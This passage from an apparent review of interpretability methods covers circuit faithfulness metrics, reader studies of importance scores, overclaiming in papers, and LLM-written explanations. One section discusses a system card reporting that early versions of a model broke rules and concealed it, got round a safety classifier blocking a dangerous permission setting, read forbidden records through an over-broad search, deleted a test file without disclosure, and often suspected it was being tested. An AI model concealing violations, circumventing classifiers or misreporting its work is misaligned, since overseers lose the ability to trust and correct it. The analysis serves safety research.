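*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the same GPT-2 circuit with small changes to the method.

| Change to the original test | Effect on the 87% |
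|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | much higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average | lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | lower |
| Take the average activation over more prompts | higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt instead of the logit differences | much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues tested it in that form, the median score was well over 100%.

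The last row concerns the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.6. If we average the logit differences first, the score is 3.6 / 4.1 = 88%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 600%, which average to 338%. The percentage can be enormous on prompts where the model barely prefers one name, and Miller and colleagues found a few in the tens of thousands. Scores also varied widely among more typical prompts, so a circuit can get a good average by overshooting on some prompts and falling short on others.

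Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they test for different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny hand-coded transformer that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only each character's position, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, and the connection seems irrelevant. But it seems essential if a researcher replaces the activation with zeros, because the model then loses the position information. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether keeping track of position is part of the task.

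### Comparing methods under one protocol

These scores are most useful for comparing methods under fixed conditions. For autoencoders at the same layer of the same model, changing the lower reference cannot change the ranking by loss recovered. The formula is equivalent to

loss recovered = 1 − (L_reconstruction − L_original) / (L_reference − L_original)

and the denominator is the same for every autoencoder. If one scores 98% and another 96%, the second does twice as much damage whatever the reference is. Across different layers or models, the denominator changes and the ranking may be meaningless. A better score also doesn't guarantee better features. *SAEBench* calls the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an autoencoder, and Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large one could reconstruct everything perfectly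 with a single active feature at a time and still reveal no structure.

For circuits, however, changing the ablation can reverse a ranking, because the ablation sets the values of everything outside the circuit and so affects the numerator of the fraction as well as the denominator.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark that fixes the tasks, models, replacement prompts and formula. Each method must produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and its score measures how far faithfulness is from 1 across the whole range, so 0 is best. On the two-names task in GPT-2 Small, random circuits scored 0.75 and the method that did best overall scored 0.03. On difficult science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, random circuits scored 0.74 and the same method scored 0.22. These scores show that the method beats random circuits by a wide margin and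 that the science questions are harder for it, and readers can see this without deciding what a figure like 87% means.

Mueller and colleagues found that the protocol still favours methods that search for circuits with the same kind of ablation the benchmark uses to test them. They also included a model they had trained to contain a known circuit. Exact patching of each connection scored best on GPT-2 Small but identified the known circuit's connections less accurately than random guessing. This may be partly because they ran this slow method on fewer examples.

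*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size by how well they behaved on new prompts, and found that faithfulness sometimes ranked the worse one higher. How often this happened depended on the ablation used for scoring. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with average activations, but that the resulting circuits were less satisfying as explanations.

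A more modest use of the score is to compare a circuit with random ones, and the results are often clear. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits did better than all 100 random sets of connections of the same size. That is good evidence that the circuits matter to the task, but not that the rest of the model can be ignored. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that components outside a circuit may handle edge cases, and an average over typical prompts can easily miss those.

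## How do readers misread importance scores?

Most people can name the top input on a chart of importance scores. In experiments, far fewer could tell which questions the chart doesn't answer, or pick the correct definition of its percentages.

### Conclusions that a chart can't support

An out-of-scope reading is a conclusion that a reader draws from an explanation that can't support it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people make this mistake in a study of 200 people in the UK, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 79% said they had little or no knowledge of machine learning.

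The participants read about a home health system that predicts whether someone has a high or low risk of a chronic disease, using measurements such as glucose, insulin and body mass index. For half the participants the system was a logistic regression, and for the other half a small decision tree. The researchers chose models they could explain exactly, so that inaccurate explanations couldn't be the cause of any misreading.

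One of the explanations was a bar chart of each measurement's overall importance to the model. For the logistic regression, the researchers took the absolute value of each coefficient. For the tree, they used a non-negative score reflecting how well each measurement separated high-risk from low-risk people in the training data. They then divided each score by the total so the bars added up to 1. The chart therefore shows how much the model relies on glucose, but not whether more glucose raises or lowers the predicted risk.

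Participants judged two statements about each explanation as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". For the bar chart, one statement described something the chart shows, for example that the model uses all seven measurements and relies most on glucose. The other said that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The correct answer to the second was "cannot infer", because the chart doesn't show whether each measurement raises or lowers the risk.

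Of the participants, 68% were right about the first statement, but the regression coefficients in the paper imply that only about 20% were right about the second. Random guessing among three answers would have scored 33%, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result, and something drew participants towards a definite answer.

Readers may have relied partly on common knowledge. Many people have heard that being overweight is bad for your health, so it is reasonable to guess that a higher body mass index raises the risk of disease, and the model may well predict this. But a reader who fills a gap with common sense will be wrong when a model behaves unexpectedly, and safety reports are written largely to identify such cases.

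Participants also seemed reluctant to say that an explanation didn't contain the answer. "Cannot infer" was correct for four of the eight statements each person judged, but people chose it only 1.9 times on average.

The results for all four explanations are below. The figures marked "about" come from the paper's regression coefficients.

| Explanation | Right about what it shows | Right about what it leaves open |
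|---|---|---|
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Map of predictions as two measurements vary | 85% | about 24% |
| Small change that would reverse the prediction | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself, as an equation or a tree | 50% | about 27% |

Participants did best at reading the bar chart and the map and rated them the easiest to understand, but were also the most likely to read too much into these two. The map shows how one person's predicted risk varies with two measurements while the others stay fixed. Xuan and colleagues picked the two measurements at random from those the model used, but participants tended to conclude that they were the most influential. Readers of a safety report that discusses three learned features out of several million could easily conclude the same about those three, whatever the reason for choosing them.

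### Confidence in the wrong answer

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When a statement concerned something the explanation does show, participants who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered incorrectly. This reversed for the statement that the bar chart gives too little information to judge, where those who misread the chart were more confident. If about 40 of the 200 participants answered correctly, the reported test statistic implies a substantial gap of roughly 0.7 standard deviations. A weaker reversal appeared when participants saw the model itself, but there was none for the other two explanations.

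Some of this gap could come from the answer options, since unsure participants might choose "cannot infer" to mean "I don't know" and then report low confidence. The researchers checked this and found that the least confident quarter of participants chose "cannot infer" only slightly more often than average (for 1.95 of the eight statements, compared with 1.88). This probably isn't the main explanation, though the check combined all eight statements and didn't test the bar chart alone.

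Participants who scored well on questions about what the explanations show were not significantly better at noticing what they leave open. More education helped a little, but a technical background and skill with graphs made no detectable difference. Asking readers what an explanation shows is therefore an incomplete test of it, because they can answer correctly and still draw conclusions that the explanation doesn't support.

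Readers may misread importance scores because they guess at what an explanation leaves out. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people for *Explanation Navigator*. When asked for information that an explanation didn't contain, the participants often made plausible assumptions about how the explanation worked and based their answers on those. Other researchers have found that people who see an explanation of one prediction assume that it describes the model's behaviour in general. Someone who reads that a phrase received 62% of the credit in one message might therefore expect the phrase to matter that much in every message.

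### What people think a percentage means

The participants in that study only had to notice that something was missing. Rago and colleagues asked 99 members of the public and 69 medical students at UK universities what the percentages represented on their SHAP and Occlusion-1 charts of cancer risk, described earlier.

Each participant saw four fictitious patients, two at low risk and two at high risk, each with QCancer's risk estimate and an explanation. Everyone saw SHAP charts for two patients. For the other two, half saw Occlusion-1 results as a chart and half saw them as sentences. A note above each explanation stated what its percentages meant.

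On the next page, participants chose the best description of a feature's percentage from four options:

- The change in predicted risk if the feature is set to its baseline value. This is correct for Occlusion-1.
- A representative importance of the feature's value compared with the baseline, based on different combinations of the other features. This is correct for SHAP.
- The part of the patient's predicted risk that is linked to the feature.
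- The risk that QCancer predicts, on average, for patients who have that value.

Rago and colleagues report the results as odds. Converted to the chance that a typical participant chose the correct description, with 95% confidence intervals, they are:

| Group | SHAP | Occlusion-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 32% (22–44%) | 25% (14–40%) |
| Medical students | 24% (11–47%) | 39% (28–52%) |

Only the medical students reading Occlusion-1 clearly beat the 25% expected from guessing, and even they were probably wrong more often than right. The correct answer closely followed the wording of the note that participants had just seen, so they had either not read the note or forgotten it one page later.

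The paper does not report which wrong answers people chose, so we can't tell how many mistook the percentages for portions of the risk. Some may have mixed up the two methods' correct definitions, since everyone saw both methods. But the Occlusion-1 figures for the 65-year-old smoker add up to about 108, which is close enough to 100 that a reader could easily take them for shares of a whole.

The researchers had expected removal effects to be easier to understand than SHAP values, but the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant in either group. The confidence intervals are wide enough that either method could still have a moderate advantage.

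### Charts, sentences and the feeling of understanding

Participants also had to name the most important feature for each patient. Rago and colleagues included this question to check that people were paying attention, but accuracy depended heavily on the format. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Format | Public, high-risk patients | Public, low-risk patients | Students, high-risk patients | Students, low-risk patients |
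|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 81% | 46% | 93% | 70% |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 85% | 57% | 84% | 88% |
| Occlusion-1 sentences | 89% | 90% | 95% | 89% |

The charts for all the low-risk patients used the same scale, so many of the bars, especially the SHAP bars, were short and hard to tell apart. About half of the public participants failed to name the longest bar. When sentences gave each figure as a number instead, nine in ten identified the largest.

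The common scale made the chart harder to read than one that stretched each patient's bars to full width, but stretching the bars would have hidden how small the effects were.

The public also felt that they understood more with the sentences, rating their understanding at 6.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 5.6 and 5.7 for the two kinds of chart. Medical students rated their understanding at 6.2 for the SHAP chart, 6.7 for the sentences and 6.8 for the Occlusion-1 chart. The public also reported trusting the sentences more than the SHAP charts.

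We can't tell whether the sentences helped people understand what the percentages meant, because the researchers combined both Occlusion-1 formats in that analysis. People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to their actual understanding. The public gave themselves at least 5.6 out of 10 for every format, but did little or no better than chance at choosing the correct definition.

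### Faith in numbers

A number can also impress readers who don't know what it measures. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021), a study of explainable AI, compared 96 American undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 online participants who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Both groups imagined being stranded on another planet and depending on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava.

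Participants watched videos of three robots that performed identical actions but explained them differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, for example that it was waiting for a gap between the boulders. Another only announced its actions, such as "I will stand still". The third displayed five numbers with many decimal places. These were Q-values, the robot's learned estimates of how good each available action was. Participants weren't told what the numbers meant or which action each one belonged to.

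Participants then ranked the robots for intelligence, and the AI students ranked the one that gave reasons highest. They placed the one with the numbers above the one that announced its actions, even though they found the numbers harder to understand. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes the comments that went with these rankings. One student wrote that maths had "an aura of intelligence". Another couldn't make sense of the numbers but expected to be able to act on them later. The students could not have learned from the numbers why one action was better than another.

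Some participants without AI knowledge also took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them. Ehsan and Riedl conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, but the rankings give only limited support for this in the group without AI knowledge. That group did not clearly prefer any robot for intelligence, and they ranked the numbers below the plain announcements on the other four measures, including confidence and understandability. The numbers made the robot seem more intelligent to the AI students, but these students were no more confident in it to do its job than in the robot that made plain announcements.

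The numbers were also the most genuine of the three explanations, because the robot did choose its actions by comparing Q-values. A separate language system had written the first robot's reasons to sound like a person thinking aloud, yet the students ranked the first robot highest on every measure. Readers may therefore place more undeserved trust in a fluent written explanation of a model's behavior than in any number.

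The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that publishing raw scores would make readers more careful. Q-values are raw scores with no familiar unit, and they still made the robot look intelligent to the people with the most training.

### Readers with professional training

Data scientists make similar mistakes with tools built for them. *Explanation Navigator* cites Kaur and colleagues (2020), who found widespread misuse of interpretability tools among data scientists, and Collaris and colleagues, who found that practitioners' expectations of importance scores didn't consistently match the assumptions behind the methods. Someone who uses SHAP every week may still not know whether the software computes the conditional or the interventional version.

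Training changes what people look for in a number. Ehsan and colleagues describe a workplace study by Passi and Jackson in which business analysts took a system's accuracy score to show whether the system was good or bad overall, while data scientists thought about the kinds of error behind the score. The data scientists' reading is better, but they had been taught what an accuracy score is. Nobody has comparable training in what "30% of the influence" means, because the definition depends on the paper.

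Medical knowledge gave a similarly narrow advantage in the QCancer experiment. The students were better than the public at identifying the top feature on most of the charts. They did no better than guessing when asked to define a SHAP percentage, which isn't a medical question.

A misread explanation doesn't always change what people do. Rago and colleagues describe an experiment in which British general practitioners saw QCancer's risk estimates for fictitious patients. The doctors' inclination to refer the patient changed in 26% of cases, but they reversed their decision in only 3%. When Pálfi and colleagues later added a chart of the factors behind each estimate, they found no further benefit and suspected that the chart was hard to understand. In another study, adding an explanation to a prediction didn't help intensive-care doctors any more than the prediction alone, and the fully trained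 ones rated the explanation's usefulness at about 2 out of 5.

Doctors can disregard a chart of importance scores because they also have the patient's history and their own judgement. Someone reviewing a safety report about a model's internals may have no other basis for a conclusion, so a misread percentage could matter more.

### Colour, word length and neighbouring words

Readers may misjudge how large a score is even when they know what it is supposed to measure. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, using text in which a stronger red highlight means that a word had more influence on a model.

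In their first experiment, 50 online participants each saw 150 short sentences from English reviews and rated, from 1 to 7, how important they thought one word in each sentence had been to the model. The researchers had assigned each word's shade at random, so it was unrelated to the word's meaning, length or position. If participants had judged by shade alone, none of those three properties should have affected the ratings.

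The shade had by far the largest effect, so people did broadly read the highlighting as intended. But several other things mattered too:

- Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight letters, then fell. The researchers suspect that the rise came from the larger coloured area behind a longer word.
- Words with strong positive or negative associations got higher ratings than nearly neutral ones.
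- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Ratings crept upwards over the course of the experiment.
- A word got a lower rating if other words in its sentence were more strongly coloured, even if its own shade was the same.

Judging each word against its neighbours resembles dividing by the maximum, except that the reader does it mentally. One participant counted four levels of highlighting in a sentence and gave the word with the third-darkest shade a 3. Readers who compare words this way will lose some information about the overall size of the scores, even if all the texts share one colour scale.

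Some participants also thought a very light shade meant that the word had no influence on the model, although on this scale it meant a small influence. Readers might therefore conclude that many lightly shaded words had no effect, even though their small scores could add up to a large one.

Other comments show participants relying on their own sense of what is important. One participant couldn't see why a full stop highlighted in red would be important and gave it a 3. The researchers call this attribute substitution, in which people who are asked what influenced the model answer the easier question of what would matter to them.

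That participant's doubts were reasonable, since the colours were random and the question asked for an opinion. But a model can rely on words that seem trivial to people. The beer-review classifiers of Zhou and colleagues relied on "a" and "the", so a reader who discounted those words whenever they were highlighted would have misjudged the classifiers.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, first with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 new participants and English reviews. In this third experiment, the colours came from integrated gradients applied to a real sentiment classifier. This table shows which effects were statistically significant in each experiment.

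| Effect on ratings | English, random colours | German, random colours | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shade | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| Order in the experiment | yes | yes | no |
| Shade compared with other words | yes | no | yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | yes | not tested | no |

Only word length distorted the ratings every time, though in German the ratings levelled off at about 15 letters instead of falling after eight. The effect of a word's meaning did not reappear in the experiment with real attribution scores, but that experiment was less able to detect small effects. It had about 3,000 ratings for ordinary highlighting instead of 7,500, because participants also saw two other displays. The comments about people's own opinions are therefore evidence that this kind of substitution happens,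 but weaker evidence that it is common.

In language models, a long or unusual word may consist of several tokens, each with its own score, a complication these experiments didn't cover. A display may show these scores separately or add them up. If readers already give longer words extra weight, that choice could make the same word look more or less important.

### Evidence about rescaling itself

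None of these experiments compared readers who saw raw scores with readers who saw the same scores as percentages. They show that people misread importance scores, but not how much of the misreading comes from the rescaling.

The details of each experiment suggest that different steps caused the misreadings. In the bar-chart study by Xuan and colleagues, readers couldn't infer the direction of an effect because the scores were already unsigned before they were divided by their sum, so undivided bars wouldn't have shown direction either. The QCancer percentages were differences in predicted risk and hadn't been scaled to add up to 100, and the robot's numbers were raw. Only the experiments with highlighted text tested how readers judge the size of a score, and they showed the scores as colours.

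A simple, direct test would be to show one group of people a message-screening model's attribution scores in log-odds, show another group the same scores as shares of the total, and ask both what the model would do if a certain phrase were deleted. The group shown percentages might do worse, because "62%" sounds like the answer to that question. But the log-odds group might also do badly, since readers who can't interpret a number sometimes take it as a sign of sophistication. The study would need a third group who saw the actual result of deleting the phrase, to check that people could answer correctly when they had the right information.

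The participants also differed from the people who read safety reports. Most were members of the public or students, and none of the four main experiments specifically recruited auditors or policymakers. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, people earned £2.75 and took about 13 minutes to work through four explanations. A professional reviewer has more time, can look up definitions and can ask the developer questions. But the models in that study had at most seven inputs and their explanations were exactly right, whereas reports on language models describe parts that readers have never seen, using methods whose accuracy is disputed.

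The experiments did not test probe readings, learned features or recovery scores. Labels could make some of these even easier to misread than a bar marked "insulin". People who see "body mass index" on a chart at least know what the model received as input. People who see a feature labelled "deception" don't know even that, so they have a lot of missing information to fill in if they rely on common sense.

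## Do papers and safety reports claim more than their scores show?

Readers sometimes overstate what a score shows because the paper or report they read already does. In one audit of a sample of interpretability papers, about half of the claims were worded more strongly than the methods could support, although that figure depends a lot on who judges the wording. Safety reports can have the same problem, especially in their summaries.

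### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues rated each of 186 claims from 50 papers twice on Pearl's three-level causal hierarchy, once for what the method could establish and once for what the paper claimed.

| Level | Typical methods | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Association | probes, attention maps, feature activations | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
| Intervention | ablation, activation patching, steering | "mediates", "causally affects", "is sufficient for" |
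| Counterfactual | tests that a component is necessary or unique | "encodes", "represents", "stores", "the circuit" |

A claim overstated its evidence if its wording was at a higher level than its method. Under these rules, researchers may write that an attention head "mediates" a behaviour if they have patched it, but not if they have only trained a probe. If they have only trained a probe and write that the model "encodes" sentiment, their wording is two levels too high.

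Of the 185 claims the audit could score, 99 (53.5%) were stronger than the method supported, 76 by one level and 23 by two. A typical one-level case was a claim to have found "the circuit" for a task, based on a patching experiment. The share of overstated claims was about 53% both in abstracts and in the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording. It averaged 64% in papers on circuits and 35% in applied papers, though the sample had only seven applied papers. Joshi and colleagues name two papers as models of good wording. One is the study of Gemini's probes by Kramár and colleagues, which describes how well the probes work rather than what the model represents.

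The coding was only moderately reliable. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 did the original coding with human oversight, and seven models, including Opus 4.5 again, then coded the same claims separately. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for wording. The wording codes missed the target of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. All seven models agreed in only 48% of cases on whether a claim went beyond its evidence.

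Joshi and colleagues conclude that 47–54% of claims use elevated language. The lower figure leaves out 12 claims flagged only for a conventional phrase such as "the circuit", which may mean only the circuit the researchers found. But individual coders' figures ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Even Opus 4.5's figure was 42% when it was run from a fixed prompt without human help. It would be safer to say that between a third and two thirds of claims use elevated language.

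The audit's findings depend heavily on how it classifies the word "encodes", which many researchers use to mean only that a probe can read something from a model's activations. The audit's coding rules treat "encodes" as the highest level of claim, but a checklist for authors in the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. A probing paper that uses the word therefore overclaims by two levels under the coding rules and not at all under the checklist. The audit also treated "may encode" the same as "encodes".

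Joshi and colleagues say they measured what a reader could take from the wording, not what the authors meant, and they warn against citing their result as evidence that the papers' findings are unreliable. One of their examples of elevated wording comes from a paper whose results several groups have replicated. But a policymaker who reads only the abstract cannot tell which sense of "encodes" the authors meant.

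### Assumptions that papers leave out

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked at whether papers state the assumptions that connect their results to their causal claims. Suppose patching a component changes a model's answer. To conclude that the component normally produces the answer, a researcher has to assume, among other things, that the patch didn't activate a route the model doesn't otherwise use. A large patching effect can't confirm this assumption, because the effect could be just as large if the assumption were false.

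Lin and Liu argue that papers often report a validation score, such as faithfulness or the size of a patching effect, where they should state their assumptions. In their first audit, one person coded ten hand-picked papers. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five used a validation score to support a causal claim without separating the score from the claim, and three partly did so. The other two kept them separate, but both were about the weaknesses of existing methods.

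In the second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers and again found none with a section on assumptions. They counted 19 or 26 that relied on validation scores instead, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements. However, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year, so they couldn't tell whether a paper had a section on assumptions. Their finding therefore adds little to the first audit, which found no such section in ten papers.

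The coders also disagreed often. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.43 on whether a validation score had replaced the assumptions and 0.26 on whether the paper disclosed any assumptions. Lin and Liu see the lower figure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but unclear coding rules could also explain it.

A paper without a section on its assumptions may still disclose its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues, whose study of the two-names circuit in GPT-2 Small was included in the first audit, didn't list their assumptions, but they looked for evidence that the circuit was incomplete and reported what they found. The ten-paper audit is good evidence that influential papers leave readers to work out the assumptions for themselves, but it doesn't show how many of the conclusions are wrong.

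### "Aware their actions were deceptive"

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Claude Mythos Preview. In rare cases, early versions of the model had broken rules and then tried to hide it. According to the card's summary, features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active in these episodes. Anthropic takes this to indicate that the models "were aware their actions were deceptive".

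The features came from a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The researchers also trained an activation verbalizer, a copy of an earlier version of the model, to describe activations in words. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can invent details, but treats a concept as present in the activations if the verbalizer mentions it consistently.

The card's detailed sections are more cautious than its summary. In one episode, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script, so the model tried to leave a way for the user to add it later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features showed the model was getting around a check, but didn't show that it considered this wrong. The episode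 appears to be one of the three the summary gives as examples of covering up.

Another episode supports the summary better. The model had instructions not to read certain records, but it ran a search that was too broad and returned the answer it was supposed to estimate. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search, but features for cheating became active after the answer appeared, which makes it less likely that the features simply respond to that kind of task. However, the model had also written in its visible reasoning that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight", which was already strong evidence of concealment. Anthropic doesn't report testing whether changing these features would have prevented the cover-up.

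To find concerning episodes during training, the researchers flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation in it was in the top 1% relative to a comparison set. A flag means that the activation was unusually high for that feature, not that the transcript is 99% likely to involve deception. If a company monitored 50 independent features this way, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would be flagged for at least one.

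Anthropic therefore discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction, and people reviewed the most concerning groups that remained. This is a sensible way to find problems, but the researchers selected the published examples for bad behaviour, so readers can't tell from them how often the same features are active during honest work.

Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 similarly says interpretability analyses indicate that Mythos 5 "is aware" that its reckless actions are transgressive.

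### A feature that can hold a behaviour back

Anthropic did intervene on features in other episodes of bad behaviour. In one, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials, and a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" peaked when the model suggested the riskiest tools. Strengthening the feature made the model search less, because it more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, because the model then kept to ordinary methods. A reader who saw only the activations might have assumed that the feature was driving the search and that strengthening it would make the model search more.

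In some other settings, moderately strengthening the features increased the bad behaviour, but strengthening them further reduced it. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both an action and a negative judgement of it. Readers therefore can't tell from a high activation whether the feature was pushing the model towards the action or holding it back, as Anthropic acknowledges in the card.

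Correlational and intervention results agreed better for directions that represent emotions. Directions for positive emotions such as "peaceful" were more active before destructive actions (for example, deleting files without permission) than before the model stopped to think. Strengthening these directions also made destructive actions more common. The experiments therefore directly support the claim that these directions affect behaviour, though few readers would have predicted this effect from the labels.

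Anthropic says it did not test another finding for a causal effect. The model deleted a test file without disclosing it, and the verbalizer's output mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens, although the model's written reasoning never mentioned grading. The researchers found no learned feature for awareness of graders, but they trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one. But the prompt said that most of the model's reward would come from passing tests, so some of the verbalizer's references to grading may just reflect the prompt.

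### When 7.6% becomes 29%

The same system card reports evidence that the model "privately considers the possibility that it's being tested" in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. To measure this, Anthropic applied the verbalizer at the start of the model's turns in simulated conversations and graded whether the descriptions suggested that the model thought it was in a test. The result depends on what one counts:

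| Unit | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| One turn | 7.6%, with another 9.4% unclear |
| One conversation, as the model sees it | 28.7%, counting only awareness the model doesn't mention |
| One full investigation, which can include several conversations | more than half |

The 29% in the summary appears to be the middle figure. Longer units give higher percentages because there are more chances for a sign to appear. If each turn independently had a 7.6% chance of containing a sign, 27% of four-turn conversations would contain at least one. Anthropic adds that some investigations end with a discussion that mentions evaluation more openly, which may raise the last figure.

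Anthropic considers the rate low enough that, together with its other evidence, it has a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations. Reporting the rate per investigation ("more than half of investigations") would make that conclusion harder to accept, and reporting it per turn ("7.6% of turns") would make it easier.

The researchers also applied the method to real coding sessions and found signs of test awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. Because this is a share of turns, it should be compared with the 7.6% of turns, not the 29% of conversations. The low rate is good evidence that the verbalizer doesn't report test awareness indiscriminately, although Anthropic notes that false signs could be more common in real situations with higher stakes. Results from a separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's.

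Anthropic also tested an early version of the model by weakening three directions related to being tested or watched. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly through more cooperation with misuse. Weakening unrelated directions had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. This shows that the three directions can influence behaviour, but it doesn't validate the 29%, because the researchers found the directions by comparing prompts and got the percentage from the verbalizer.

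Anthropic had described its interpretability methods more modestly in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, as tools it had "experimented with". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes that card's account of a similar steering experiment, which gives two possible explanations for the increase in misuse. The model might cooperate with misuse more in real life than in tests, or suspecting a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the suspicion would protect real users too. Giving both explanations was careful, because the experiment doesn't establish which is right. thezvi remarks that it should not be very hard to find out.

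### Explanations written by language models

Companies can also have a language model turn attribution scores into text. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes systems that turn SHAP values into stories with causes and effects. In one example, a loan applicant reads that the bank refused the loan because of a 70% likelihood of credit risk. The main factor given is the length of the loan, since the applicant asked for 48 months and approved applicants averaged about 18.

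A SHAP value doesn't show what would happen if the loan's length changed, though an applicant could easily conclude that a shorter loan would have been approved. The comparison with approved applicants came from an average the researchers had put in the prompt, not from the SHAP value.

The 70% may also be misleading, because the researchers trained the classifier with weights that make good and bad risks count equally. If a score of 70% is calibrated for an even mix but only 30% of applicants are bad risks, the actual risk is 50%.

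The language model can add its own biases. When the prompt disclosed a personal attribute such as sex or race, the stories for some groups had less explanation or a more negative tone, even though the classifier had not used that attribute. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that these tended to be groups that had faced discrimination or that stereotypes link to worse outcomes. Leaving the attribute out of the prompt mostly removed these differences. The stories also contained plausible but false statements, which a more accurate language model largely avoided.

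*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) gives an example of a short story about a student's predicted performance in which the language model gave one feature a value of 5 instead of 4, reversed the direction of another feature's contribution and swapped the ranks of two features. He and Martens's system extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the story, compares them with the SHAP table and asks the language model to correct any mistakes. The best version reduced the number of stories with such errors by 90% after three rounds.

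This check would not catch a false causal claim. In the diabetes simulation, for example, a story in which a large breakfast protected the patient could have the correct rank, sign and value and still be wrong.

People do feel that written explanations help. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 online participants seven charts, each with and without an explanation by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. With the explanations, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both increases were statistically significant. But the researchers didn't test what participants understood, and in the QCancer experiment, people's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to how much they understood.

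Some of the extra trust may come from reported gains in accuracy rather than a better understanding of the chart. The researchers instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to mention improvements in accuracy where the source reported them. Its explanation of a circuit-board heatmap, for instance, included the fact that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Participants who saw only the chart didn't get this information.

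In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether written explanations improve decisions, using two language models as judges instead of people. The judges saw forecasts of a household's electricity use with SHAP values and accuracy figures, and sometimes a written explanation too. The explanations did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy on any of the five tasks.

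In one task, the judges estimated how large a forecast's error was. Some saw an explanation written for a different week:

| Explanation | Correct estimates | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised confidence. That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence. The increase from the wrong week's explanation narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the lack of a significant difference between the two kinds of explanation doesn't prove they have the same effect.

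In the task with the clearest result, the researchers gave the forecasting model past electricity readings that were wrong for the season. The judges recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when they had no written explanation, but only 15% when they had one. The explanations were based on the SHAP values for the altered readings, so an explanation could match those values exactly and still make a bad forecast sound reasonable.

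## Which ways of reporting reduce misreading?

Readers make fewer mistakes when told which questions a chart of scores can't answer, and fewer still when they also get the answer from a suitable source. This is the main finding of the Explanation Navigator study by Xuan and colleagues, the most direct test of a remedy so far. Researchers have also proposed several checklists for reporting scores, but the papers that propose them don't test whether they help readers understand the results.

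### A chatbot that explains what a chart leaves out

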